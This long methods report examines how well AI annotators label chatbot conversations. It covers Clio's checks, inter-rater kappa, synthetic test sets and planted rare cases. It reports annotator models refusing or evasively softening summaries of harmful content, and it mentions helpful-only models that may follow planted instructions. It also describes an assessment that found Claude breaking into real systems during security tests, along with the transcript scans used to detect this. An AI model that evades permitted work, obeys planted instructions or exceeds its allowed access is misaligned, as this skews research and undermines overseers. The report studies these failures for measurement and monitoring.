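In tests of nine models by Chu and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged an average of only 40% of the summaries of harmful passages. The other 60% must include open refusals, softened summaries, and accurate summaries too dry to trigger the classifier, but the study doesn't separate them. Across all nine tasks, the classifier flagged 4% of Llama 3's outputs and 44% of Qwen3's, so two annotators could give very different impressions of the same harmful conversations.

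People also find evasion hard to identify. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two graduate students sorted chatbot replies into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. Their agreement was 97% for refusals but only 49% for partial refusals.

As with omissions, a high concern score beside a harmless-looking summary can reveal evasion, unless the annotator softens both.

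### What a team can do about it

The simplest remedy is to record refusal as a separate outcome and publish the rate, so that readers can work out the limits themselves. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the rate for each group, with a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. *XGUARD* (2025), which has a model rate the severity of extremist text, instead marks any answer without a readable score as "Uncertain", which could combine refusals with garbled replies.

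Many programs detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but this can miss some. Kashif and colleagues' search at first missed 20 refusals because the model had typed a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. As a result, the model seemed to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the correct figure was 1.76. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a trained classifier agreed with people more than phrase matching did, although people disagreed with each other on about 11% of replies.

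A team can also present the task more clearly as analysis. Sun and colleagues split the labelling into a mock trial, in which one copy of the model argued that a post was hateful, another defended the post, and a third decided. GPT-5's refusals fell from 261 to 77. However, several models that had refused nothing now refused six posts each, and restructuring the task this much can also alter the labels. Stating a research purpose wasn't enough for the Llama models that read the survivors' interviews. Chu and colleagues found that telling a model to check the input for safety made harmful output much rarer, so such reminders don't belong in an annotator's prompt.

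Sending refused conversations to a second annotator could work very well, given how little most of Sun and colleagues' models refused. Anthropic's developer tools can do this automatically, and Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that the system marks the replies where it happened. But a different model then labels many of the most harmful conversations. If it is stricter or more lenient than the first, harmful and harmless conversations are no longer measured by the same standard. A team can check for this by having the second model also label a random sample of the conversations the first one labeled.

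Human review gives the most information for the effort. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the 1,090 refused conversations, chosen at random, and finds 55 harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share of all the refusals is then about 45% to 65%, which narrows the estimated harmful share of all traffic from 1.4–2.5% to about 1.9–2.1%. But human review exposes a few people to a lot of distressing material, and in a privacy-protected research run nobody is allowed to open the conversations.

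The most direct remedy is a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. AI companies already use such models internally to test what a model could do without its safeguards. A helpful-only annotator should describe nearly any content, but it would also comply with nearly all harmful requests. Chu and colleagues got the harmful passages for their study from a small uncensored model, and OpenAI's classifier flagged 1,357 of its 2,500 answers as harmful.

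A more capable model would be much more dangerous if someone stole it or an employee misused it. It seems reasonable to run one only inside the pipeline, with fixed prompts, a log of every use and no way for staff to chat with it. Outside researchers usually can't get access to such a model from a leading company, so they couldn't repeat the analysis. Removing refusals also doesn't make the labels accurate, and a model trained only to follow instructions may be more likely to obey instructions that a user has planted in the conversation.

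### Harmless text that looks harmful

Annotators also make the opposite mistake and label harmless conversations as harmful because of the words they contain. A test called XSTest checks for this with prompts such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a recent safety classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. These prompts are deliberately tricky, so 4% is a good result, and the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

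Surface wording also seems to cause many unnecessary refusals. Of the 109 harmless posts that GPT-5 refused in Sun and colleagues' test, 90 had text that would be hateful on its own but wasn't in combination with the image.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for such errors in Anthropic's own safety classifiers by searching for clusters that the classifiers flagged often but that had low concern scores. The classifiers had wrongly flagged security-related programming questions, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain many personal details. The classifiers had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. This method treats the concern score as correct, so it can't find mistakes that the score and the classifiers share.

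Mental health conversations are particularly difficult to label because people in ordinary distress and people in real danger use much of the same language. *Beyond Simulations* examined 10,000 sessions with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A model flagged 576 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 300 of these, and clinicians who read the other 276 found 45 real cases and 231 false alarms, so at least 40% of the model's flags were wrong. The researchers had deliberately made the check sensitive by running the model four times and counting a session if any run flagged it. That is sensible for finding people at risk, but the 576 flags would greatly overstate how common suicidal thoughts are.

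Including labelled examples in the prompt may help. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, GPT-4o mini had trouble distinguishing suicidal language from general depression or anxiety when given only instructions, so the researchers added eight examples.

Over-labelling can also hide the effect of refusals. In the earlier example, suppose the annotator wrongly labels 0.6% of the harmless conversations it answers as harmful, which adds 585 to the 1,400 it labels correctly. After dropping refusals, the analyst gets 1,985 / 98,910, or 2.0%, which matches the true share. Yet 29% of the flagged conversations are harmless, and 600 harmful ones are not flagged.

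## Checking the output against human readers

Missed cases and false alarms can cancel out in a published total, so someone has to read individual conversations and compare them with the annotator's output to find the errors. The score from this check depends heavily on how the tester sets it up.

### Which conversations to read

A random sample shows how well the annotator does on ordinary traffic, but it contains few rare cases. If one conversation in 200 is dangerous, a tester has to read about 10,000 conversations to find 50 dangerous ones. Reading only the conversations the annotator flagged is much quicker, but it measures only precision and leaves recall unknown.

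In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers used a model to label online workers' exchanges with ChatGPT during paid research tasks. One label recorded whether a task had explicitly banned AI. A random sample of 100 tasks contained too few bans to test this label, so the researchers read all 73 AI-assisted submissions the model had flagged and confirmed 61 (84%). They couldn't estimate recall, because any bans the model had missed were outside the 73.

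To measure recall, reviewers have to read conversations the annotator didn't flag, most of which are harmless. Suppose an annotator flags 70 of 1,000 conversations, 40 of them correctly, and a reviewer reads 100 of the other 930 without finding a missed case. By a common rule of thumb, when a reviewer finds no missed cases in n conversations, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 3/n, here 3%. At that rate, the annotator would have missed about 28 cases, and its recall would be 59%. Finding no missed cases in 100 conversations is therefore only weak evidence of high recall.

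Some testers deliberately read more of the rare cases, then weight the results to correct for it. To check their task-completion label, Hicke and Tomlinson drew 300 conversations equally from those the model had labelled complete, partly complete and incomplete. The model agreed with one researcher on 52% of them and with the other on 39%. After weighting the results to match the mix of labels in the whole collection, they estimated agreement at 72% and 81%. Agreement rose because weighting gave more influence to the common label, on which the model did better. The weighted figures estimate how often the model is right overall, but the low unweighted figures are a concern for anyone studying failed conversations.

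The tester also has to check the same unit that the final figures describe, because high agreement on messages doesn't guarantee high agreement on conversations. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, the model and the lead author each judged whether 362 exchanges concerned the worker's current task, and they agreed on 94% (kappa 0.84). When the researchers counted a whole task as positive if any of its exchanges was positive, agreement fell to 87% (kappa 0.72), because a single wrong label could change the result for the task.

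### What the raters see

Raters who see the model's answer first may accept it because it is plausible, even if they would have chosen something else on their own. This is called anchoring. Suppose that raters who label conversations without seeing the model's answer would agree with it 75% of the time. If seeing the answer first leads them to accept it in half of the remaining cases, measured agreement rises to 87.5%, although the model's labels haven't changed.

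When labels come from a fixed set, raters can choose one before they see the model's, so that it doesn't influence them. Raters did this in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four-country study. Summaries are harder to check this way because two good summaries can differ in wording and emphasis. A rater could instead list a conversation's main requests before reading the summary, then check which ones the summary includes. A rater who only checks whether each statement in the summary is true can easily miss what it leaves out.

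Raters cannot be blind to the model's labels if they know it flagged every conversation they read. Mixing in some unflagged conversations solves this and also provides some evidence about recall.

### How many raters and how many conversations

When only one annotator labels each conversation, nobody can tell whether a mismatch with the model's label is the model's mistake or the annotator's. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four trained annotators labelled 12,980 records of retail conversations, but each record went to only one of them, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the annotators would have disagreed. They recommend giving a shared subset to several annotators in future. Having all four label the same 500 records would have let the researchers measure disagreement with about 12% more readings.

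When raters disagree, the tester can take a majority vote, ask a senior colleague to decide, or have the raters discuss the case. Each approach produces a single reference label, which hides the disagreement. Dropping disputed cases makes the model's score too high, as it did in the four-country study.

The number of conversations determines the margin of error. For an expected accuracy p and a desired margin m on either side, a random sample needs roughly

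n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If accuracy is 90%, a margin of error of six points requires 96 conversations, three points requires 384, and one point requires nearly 3,500. The formula applies to each group separately, so a company that wanted three-point margins for each of 15 languages would need about 5,800 conversations and raters for every language.

### Anthropic's review of Clio

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage of Clio by hand. For the summaries, raters read 200 conversations without any metadata, alongside Claude's summary of each, and judged whether the summary accurately reflected the conversation. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans, and half were conversations whose last turn Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful.

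The raters also checked the titles of 183 clusters and 183 higher-level categories, again divided between ordinary and flagged conversations. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes:

| | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries judged accurate | 93% (86–97%) | 98% (93–99%) |
| Cluster titles judged accurate | 99% (95–100%) | 96% (90–99%) |
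| Higher-level titles judged accurate | 95% (89–98%) | 99% (94–100%) |

The usual margin of error doesn't work well this close to 100%. For 98 correct out of 100 it would give an upper limit of 100.7%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

So between 3% and 14% of summaries of ordinary conversations could be inaccurate by the raters' standard. Summaries of flagged conversations scored five points higher, but with 100 in each group that difference could be due to chance. Tamkin and colleagues also report a combined figure of 96%, which gives flagged conversations half the weight. Flagged conversations make up far less than half of real traffic, so the 93% for ordinary conversations is the better figure for a study of ordinary use.

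A sample of 100 is too small to measure rare errors well. If summaries credited users with something only the chatbot had said in 1% of conversations, the ordinary half would have a 37% chance of containing no example (0.99¹⁰⁰). Across a million conversations, the same error would affect 10,000. The sample also can't show how well Clio works in a language that makes up 1% of traffic, because it would probably contain only one or two conversations in that language.

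The set-up favoured Clio somewhat. Raters saw the summary instead of writing their own, they worked for the company that built Clio, and they could judge that a summary "accurately reflects the exchange" even if it left something out. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many raters took part or how often they agreed. But the raters evidently didn't approve every plausible-looking summary, since the fault they found most often was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out requests.

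### The concern score and the clusters

Raters scored the same 200 conversations for concern on Clio's scale from 1 to 5, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the model's. This measure compares how the two sets of scores rank the conversations, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Tamkin and colleagues chose it because analysts use the scores to compare conversations.

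A rank correlation can't show whether a model scores everything too high. If people gave four conversations scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be a perfect 1. But an analyst who used the model's scores to count conversations rated 4 or higher would find two instead of one.

The mix of conversations probably raised the correlation as well. Suppose people and the model both score every ordinary conversation 1 or 2 and every flagged one 4 or 5, but choose between the two options by tossing separate coins. Their scores would be unrelated within each half, yet the expected correlation across all 200 conversations would be 0.90. Clio surely does better than coin tosses, but 0.84 is still mostly evidence that the score separates clearly worrying conversations from ordinary ones. It is much weaker evidence that a 3 is worse than a 2 in a random sample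 of traffic. Separate correlations for the two halves would have settled the matter.

Raters checked 5,904 cluster assignments, about 32 per cluster, and found that an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock being placed in a cluster about business case studies. When raters rejected the title of a flagged cluster, it was usually because the title described the type of harm too generically.

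The paper illustrates these judgements with summaries, not transcripts. If raters worked from the summaries, they could not have noticed when an inaccurate summary had put a conversation in the wrong cluster. As a rough estimate, if 93% of ordinary summaries are accurate, 97% of assignments are correct, and the errors are independent, about 90% of conversations have both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster.

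### OpenAI's check on WildChat

Nobody on OpenAI's research team read the ChatGPT messages in its usage study, so Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on public conversations from WildChat. The appendix on the test covers all five kinds of label. A commentary on the blog Thoughtful Technologist gives the sample as 149 conversations, which is small for a list of 24 topics. If the sample had the same mix of topics as ChatGPT, about six conversations would be about programming and three about relationships and personal reflection. A sample that small can't show whether the 1.9% share that OpenAI reports for relationships is accurate.

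The commentary also reports how well the human labellers agreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.46 for topic but only 0.13, barely better than chance, for interaction quality, the label that records whether a user's next message sounds satisfied or dissatisfied. Chatterji and colleagues nevertheless use this label for one of their more striking results, that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025. They also compared the label with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These seem a better standard than an outsider's guess about someone's mood, although only some users give them. The ratio is hard to interpret without strong evidence from those ratings.

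Distinguishing work from other use is easier for both people and models. In *When Less Is More* (2026), three annotators sorted 1,000 queries from a platform's logs into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and personal. The annotators and the model had the same query text and information about the user's job. Fleiss's kappa (for more than two raters) was 0.87 among the annotators, and the model's kappa with their majority label was 0.82. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. The classifier was different from OpenAI's and had job information that OpenAI's lacked, but the result suggests that models can label work use about as consistently as people do.

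### Whether results on public conversations carry over

Companies often test the annotator model on public conversations because people are allowed to read them, then apply the same prompt to private ones. The test results carry over only if both kinds are equally difficult for the model to annotate.

WildChat covers different subjects from private traffic. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts there, which were not a prominent use of Claude.ai. Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots?* that two Washington Post journalists sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries and found 21% creative writing and roleplay, 18% homework help and 7% coding. Tamkin and colleagues put coding at 15–25% in every collection they examined, including WildChat, so estimates of what this public dataset contains depend on who sorts it and how.

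Conversation length may matter more than subject. Shi and colleagues note that most WildChat conversations have only one turn. Clio's summaries, however, failed most often on long conversations. Suppose that summaries are wrong for 3% of short conversations and 15% of long ones. If long conversations make up 10% of the public collection and 40% of private traffic, a test on the public collection will show an error rate of 4.2%, while the rate on private traffic is 7.8%.

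Tuning can inflate the public score further. Anthropic, for example, revised its definitions until Claude matched human labels on WildChat more than 80% of the time. When researchers revise until a score is high enough, that score is likely to be slightly too high, because some revisions will fit quirks of the test conversations. Researchers can guard against this by testing on fresh conversations. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers used a model to label the work activities that users of Microsoft's chatbot wanted help with, and tested the finished prompt on 100 conversations they had set aside. The model's average kappa with three annotators was 0.39 for the user's goal, compared with 0.43 on the conversations used during tuning. This small drop suggests that tuning had inflated the score only slightly.

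Even a fresh test set from WildChat may not show how well a model handles conversations from other sources. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, where some questions that had worked on WildChat failed on real Claude traffic. It seems reasonable to trust a public test for a simple label such as work use, and to treat it as a preliminary check for labels that need more judgement.

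### When people disagree with each other

People's labels are not a perfect standard, because a request can have more than one sensible label. For example, Thoughtful Technologist tried OpenAI's intent prompt on a request about how to make an email look more professional. The model chose Asking, but Thoughtful Technologist would have chosen Doing because the user wants a better email.

Several studies measured how often people disagreed with each other as well as with the model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three annotators sort users' messages as collaborative or directive. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, labelled what people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot for, such as schooling, paid work or leisure. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, labelled whether chatbots kept,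 softened, dropped or replaced their claims after users challenged an answer.

| Label | Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work | *When Less Is More* | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| User is satisfied | Shi and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Purpose of use | Daepp and Slaughter | 0.61 | 0.55 and 0.66 |
| User is dissatisfied | Shi and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.50 |
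| What happened to the claim | Alnasser and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Work activity the user wants help with | *Working with AI* | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Collaborative or directive | *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Task completed | Hicke and Tomlinson | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |

The studies use slightly different versions of kappa, so small differences between rows mean little. In most rows, the model agrees with people almost as much as people agree with each other. On the collaborative–directive label, however, people agree only moderately and the model still falls well short of them. A close match can be weaker evidence than it seems, although researchers often conclude from it that the model is as good as a human annotator.

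Daepp and Slaughter labelled 756 conversations without seeing GPT-4o-mini's answers. The model agreed with one researcher more than the two researchers agreed with each other (0.66 against 0.61), but it agreed less with the other researcher (0.55). Daepp and Slaughter conclude that the model is at least as reliable as a second human coder, but only one of the two comparisons supports this.

The classifier looks about as good as a person on the later set, but clearly worse on an earlier set of 590 conversations, which the researchers used to develop the prompt. On the earlier set, the two people agreed with each other at 0.85, while the model agreed with each of them at only 0.69. Compared with the labels the researchers had settled on or shared, the model scored 0.74 on both sets. The level of agreement between the people differed between the sets, and it is unclear why.

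Daepp and Slaughter argue that the score of 0.74 shows the disagreements reflect real ambiguity rather than systematic error. But on the later set, that score covers only the 70% of conversations that both people labeled the same way. Those are presumably the easier ones, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles the rest.

Similar kappas can also come from different mistakes. In Alnasser and colleagues' test, two experts agreed on what had happened to the chatbot's claim in 69 of 100 replies. On those 69, where the right answer should have been fairly clear, the model matched them only 45% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved fine distinctions, such as whether a claim had been kept or softened. When the researchers merged the four options into two, kept or dropped, the model matched the experts 85% of the time.

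That row of the table also compares kappas from different sets of replies, 320 for the model's 0.52 and a subset of 100 for the experts' 0.54. Even if the model had agreed with the main expert in all 31 disputed cases, it would have matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100, compared with 71% of the full 320. The subset must have been harder for the model, so it isn't fair to compare the two kappas directly.

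A near-human kappa doesn't guarantee an accurate count. The model in Shi and colleagues' test was almost as consistent as people in detecting dissatisfied users, but its recall was 48% and its precision was 83%, so it flagged only about 58% as many dissatisfied users as the human labels did (0.484 / 0.833).

### Whether a model can beat its human graders

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not a ceiling for the model, though it is often described as one. Suppose the true answer to a yes-or-no label is "yes" half the time, and each person is right 85% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two people will agree in 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²), a kappa of 0.49. A perfect annotator would agree with each person in 85% of cases, a kappa of 0.70. A model that only matches the human kappa of 0.49 is making about as many mistakes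 as a person.

This calculation assumes that each message has one right label. When a message fits two, more careful raters won't resolve the ambiguity, and changing the categories usually works better.

Models sometimes do better than ordinary annotators when both are judged against an expert's answers. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a checker of summaries of Airbnb support cases. For 522 cases, an expert auditor decided whether the summary covered the customer's problem, captured the support agent's commitments and was truthful. The human annotators' answers were decided by majority over three passes.

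| | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, annotators | F1, model | F1, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's problem | 97.4% | 95.9% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Agent's commitments | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | 93.5% | 92.9% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Accuracy is high for both the model and the annotators because one answer is much more common than the other. Both struggled with the less common answer, which matters more, as measured by F1 (here, a combination of precision and recall on that answer). The model was better overall and about 15 times faster, but its recall on the customer's problem was slightly lower than the annotators'.

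The size of the advantage is uncertain. The published rates imply that only about a dozen cases had the less common answer for commitments, and that the model found roughly seven of them while the annotators found four. There was also only one expert. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the human label is correct when a model and a hired annotator disagree.

### The alternative annotator test

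*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a more formal way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same set of items. The tester sets one person aside and compares both that person's labels and the model's with the labels from the rest of the group. On each item, whichever of the two is closer to the group scores a point, and both score if they tie. The tester repeats this until each person has been set aside once.

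Suppose Ana and Ben label a conversation "work", Cai labels it "personal", and the model chooses "work":

| Person set aside | Person's agreement with the other two | Model's agreement with the same two | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Both |
| Ben | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Both |
| Cai | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Model |

The model doesn't have to score as many points as the person. Because it is cheaper and faster, the test gives it an allowance, ε, and asks whether

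model's share of points > person's share of points − ε

by more than chance would explain. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several comparisons.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the model passes. Suppose that over 100 conversations the model and Ana tie on 78, the model is closer to the group on 10, and Ana is closer on 12. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 88% and Ana's is 90%, with a standard error of about 4.7 points on the difference. With an allowance of 10 points, the model exceeds the required share by 8 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which is just enough to pass a single comparison. With an allowance of 5 points, it exceeds the required share by only 3 points, which is too little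 to pass. With an allowance of 20 points, it passes easily.

This is a fairer test than comparing two kappas, because the person and the model face the same items and the same judges. But it rewards agreement with the group, so a model can pass by repeating a mistake that most people make. It also doesn't show whether the model's errors all push a percentage in the same direction. The test needs three people, so it can't be applied to many existing checks. Daepp and Slaughter had two, as did Alnasser and colleagues, and the four-country study had one.

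### Who outside a company can check

Outside researchers can rarely compare a company's labels with the conversations. The groups in Anthropic's pilot couldn't, but they could still partly test the labels by asking the same question in several wordings and seeing whether the percentages changed. They could also ask about something that a simple program can measure, such as the number of turns, and compare the model's answer with the program's. Neither method would catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

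Anthropic itself could look for such errors. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a small number of employees may open conversations for limited purposes such as enforcing the company's rules or auditing its safety systems. If Anthropic extended this access to outside studies, two employees could each label 400 random conversations blind for every new question, and the company could publish the table of agreements. At three minutes per conversation, each employee would need 20 hours. This would intrude on privacy, since someone would read 400 people's conversations, but a study of 250,000 conversations would then have a measured error rate.

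Microsoft allowed something close to this. Daepp and Slaughter, one from Microsoft and one from the University of Washington, read the conversations in their test sets after filters had removed personal details. However, the paper describes both as internal reviewers, and they deleted the conversations when they finished. That protects users, but nobody can check the human labels again.

Donated conversations are the main alternative, because outsiders can read them with the users' consent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used them to find the problem with the Expressing label, which no one could have found from OpenAI's percentages alone. Donors aren't typical users, and they may hold back their most sensitive conversations. But a company could still run its actual annotator on donated conversations and release the labels, so that outsiders could compare those labels with their own without reading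 anyone else's conversations.

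## Checking the output against invented conversations and other models

Human review is slow and intrudes on users' privacy, so companies also test their pipelines in ways that require little human reading. They can invent conversations whose labels they already know, or they can treat another model's labels as correct. Either method can cover many thousands of conversations. But models usually write the invented conversations, so with both methods the reference labels may miss the same things as the model being tested. If neither model recognizes a certain kind of scam, they will agree on every conversation about it, and their shared mistake will count as a success.

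### Clio's test with invented conversations

Anthropic's staff wrote 20 broad categories by hand for an ordinary set of conversations, such as "financial planning and investment", and 18 for a concerning set, such as "inquiries about illegal drug manufacturing". A helpful-only version of Claude split each category into narrower ones, such as questions about how the S&P 500 has performed against other share indexes. Claude then wrote several opening prompts for each narrower category, varying the length, tone and language at random, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations and 19,488 concerning ones, spread evenly over 15 languages.

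Clio summarized the conversations and clustered the summaries as usual. In the scored run, it then assigned each small cluster to the hand-written category that fitted best, instead of creating its own broader categories as it did in the unscored run described earlier. A conversation counted as correct if its cluster ended up in the category that Claude had written the conversation for. Tamkin and colleagues report 94% accuracy on the ordinary set and 84% on the concerning set, where random guessing would score 5% or 6%.

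Clio assigns whole clusters, so some errors are unavoidable by the last step. If a cluster contains 92 conversations about investment and eight about the philosophy of money, even the best assignment gets eight wrong. The overall score doesn't separate these errors from cases where Clio assigned a whole cluster wrongly.

This test improves on the manual review by running the steps together. A summary that sends a conversation to the wrong cluster lowers the score, whereas a reviewer who checks each step separately might not connect the bad summary to the wrong cluster. But the test detects only errors big enough to move a conversation into a different broad category. When Clio changed a WildChat user's "video marketing" to "digital marketing", the summary was slightly wrong but would still fit any category about marketing. A summary that left out half of a user's investment questions would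 also count as correct. The 94% therefore measures accuracy on broad topics and doesn't measure how accurate the summaries are in detail, or how well a model labels intent or distress.

Tamkin and colleagues also find that the measured size of each category is close to its true size. This test is easier to pass than the one that produced the 94% figure, because errors can cancel out. If Clio puts 50 investment conversations under philosophy and 50 philosophy conversations under investment, both totals are still exactly right.

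Accuracy on the ordinary set was similar in all 15 languages. It was highest in English (95.4%), Ukrainian (95.2%) and Spanish (95.0%), and lowest in Turkish (93.5%) and Georgian (92.7%). Each language had about 1,300 conversations, so the margin of error is about 1.3 points and most of these differences mean little. Even the gap between English and Georgian, the widest among 105 possible pairs, could be partly due to chance. This is good evidence that Clio can handle clearly written text in many languages. But the Georgian that Claude wrote is probably tidier than what Georgians type, which may include Latin letters or phrases in Russian and English. The paper doesn't break down accuracy by language for the concerning set.

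### Why the concerning conversations scored lower

Tamkin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop from 94% to 84%, and each has a different implication for how far to trust Clio.

Claude may have been evasive when it summarized or grouped harmful conversations. That would be a fault in the pipeline, and it would affect real traffic too.

Claude may also have been evasive when it wrote the conversations. The paper mentions the helpful-only version only for the subcategories, so the ordinary version seems to have written the conversations. If Claude wrote a harmless chat about first aid for the category on dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, the reference label is wrong, Clio loses a point for describing the chat correctly, and the 84% figure is too low.

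Some categories also overlap. A conversation claiming that vaccines contain microchips would fit both "Questions about fringe conspiracy theories" and "Discussions promoting pseudoscientific health practices", but only one counts as correct.

The paper doesn't measure how much each reason contributed. A person could estimate this in a day or two by reading 200 of the roughly 3,100 concerning conversations that Clio misplaced and sorting the errors by cause. Reading them wouldn't violate anyone's privacy, since no user wrote them.

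Evasive writing could also make the 84% figure too high for the worst content. The requests Claude is least willing to write are probably the ones an annotator is most likely to refuse or soften. If so, the test contains too few of the conversations on which Clio would do worst.

### Why real traffic is harder

Claude wrote each invented conversation to fit one narrow topic, while real conversations often drift between topics. The invented categories are also much more even in size than real ones. The 18 concerning categories average 1,083 conversations, and academic cheating, a fairly small one, has 763. In real traffic, a safety team may be looking for something that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

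Anthropic also ran Clio on the two sets separately, so the test didn't require it to find a few conversations about making drugs among thousands about cooking and tax, as safety work usually does. When every conversation in a set is concerning, k-means can use all of its clusters for kinds of harm.

The test is also easier because it relied almost entirely on models from one family. Claude wrote a conversation to fit a category, and other Claude models then inferred the category from the conversation. Text that a model writes from a label tends to make the label obvious, while a real user may paste in an error message and add only "still broken". The Claude models probably also share assumptions about borderline cases, such as whether a question about karma is theology or self-help. Clio's score on real conversations could be well below 94%, just as the error-sorting methods described earlier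 did far worse on real data than on synthetic data.

*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that flags harmful text, such as romance scams and bullying. The service caught 93.6% of overt cases and 88.2% of subtle ones, so it missed subtle cases nearly twice as often. It caught 92.7% of harmful single messages and 87.7% of harmful conversations, and it wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless messages and 3.1% of harmless conversations. A test made of short, explicit requests will therefore tend to overstate a classifier's accuracy.

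*SITO* also includes harmless texts that differ from harmful ones by only minimal edits. The service wrongly flagged seven of 36 such texts written in Ukrainian, but none of 12 translated into Ukrainian. With only 12 translated texts, the difference could easily be chance, but it suggests companies shouldn't rely on translations to test other languages.

People could make a test like Clio's more realistic by writing some of the conversations themselves, with typing errors, changes of subject and requests with no stated purpose. The writers would need to see the category definitions but not the annotator's prompt, so that they didn't write to suit it. If accuracy was 94% on the conversations Claude wrote and 80% on the ones people wrote, the company would know roughly how much the easier text had raised the score.

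### Planting rare cases

A tester can find out how well a pipeline detects rare behaviour by hiding invented conversations in ordinary traffic. For example, the tester could add 20 conversations about forging prescriptions to 100,000 ordinary ones, run the whole pipeline, and ask an analyst who doesn't know what to look for to list any worrying uses. Repeating this with 5, 50 and 200 planted conversations would show how common a behaviour has to be before an analyst notices it. Each of these tests needs many runs with different behaviours, because even 30 successes in 30 runs would leave open a failure rate of up to 10%, by the rule of thumb from the previous section.

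Real incidents that a company already knows about can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, which Anthropic found weeks later. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

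Finding all four incidents is reassuring but proves little about recall, since a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the scan, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

The original miss seems to have come from the choice of transcripts rather than from a model misreading them. A test that gives planted conversations directly to the annotator would miss this kind of error, so testers should put those conversations in the company's storage before the pipeline takes its sample.

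### The test of the privacy auditor

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy auditor, the model that removes clusters with identifying details, on 1,237 examples. Of these, 607 came from real clusters that preserved privacy. Models and human annotators made the other 630 by subtly editing such clusters to add fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details. The auditor classified 98% of the examples correctly.

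One strength of the test is that both kinds of example cover the same subjects, so the auditor can't score well just by treating some topics as private. At 98% accuracy, it made about 25 errors, but the paper doesn't report how many were missed leaks and how many were false alarms. If they were all missed leaks, the auditor missed 4% of the leaks, and if they were all false alarms, it would have discarded 4% of the acceptable clusters.

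Real leaks may be harder to spot than planted ones. A description might mention a rare illness, an unusual job and a small town, which could identify someone only in combination. Models helped to write the planted leaks, so the test probably favours the kinds of private detail that models readily produce. The test also used only text from clusters, so it gives weaker support to Anthropic's estimates, made with the same auditor, of how many raw conversations and summaries contained private information. This is especially true for raw conversations, because identifying details can be scattered over many messages in a long transcript.

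### Using one model to judge another

Real conversations avoid the problem of artificial text, but they come without known labels, so companies often use a stronger or more expensive model to label them. In a study of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations, Tamkin and colleagues judged Anthropic's safety classifiers against Clio's concern scores, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned and the researchers treated as the ground truth. Across clusters, the average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

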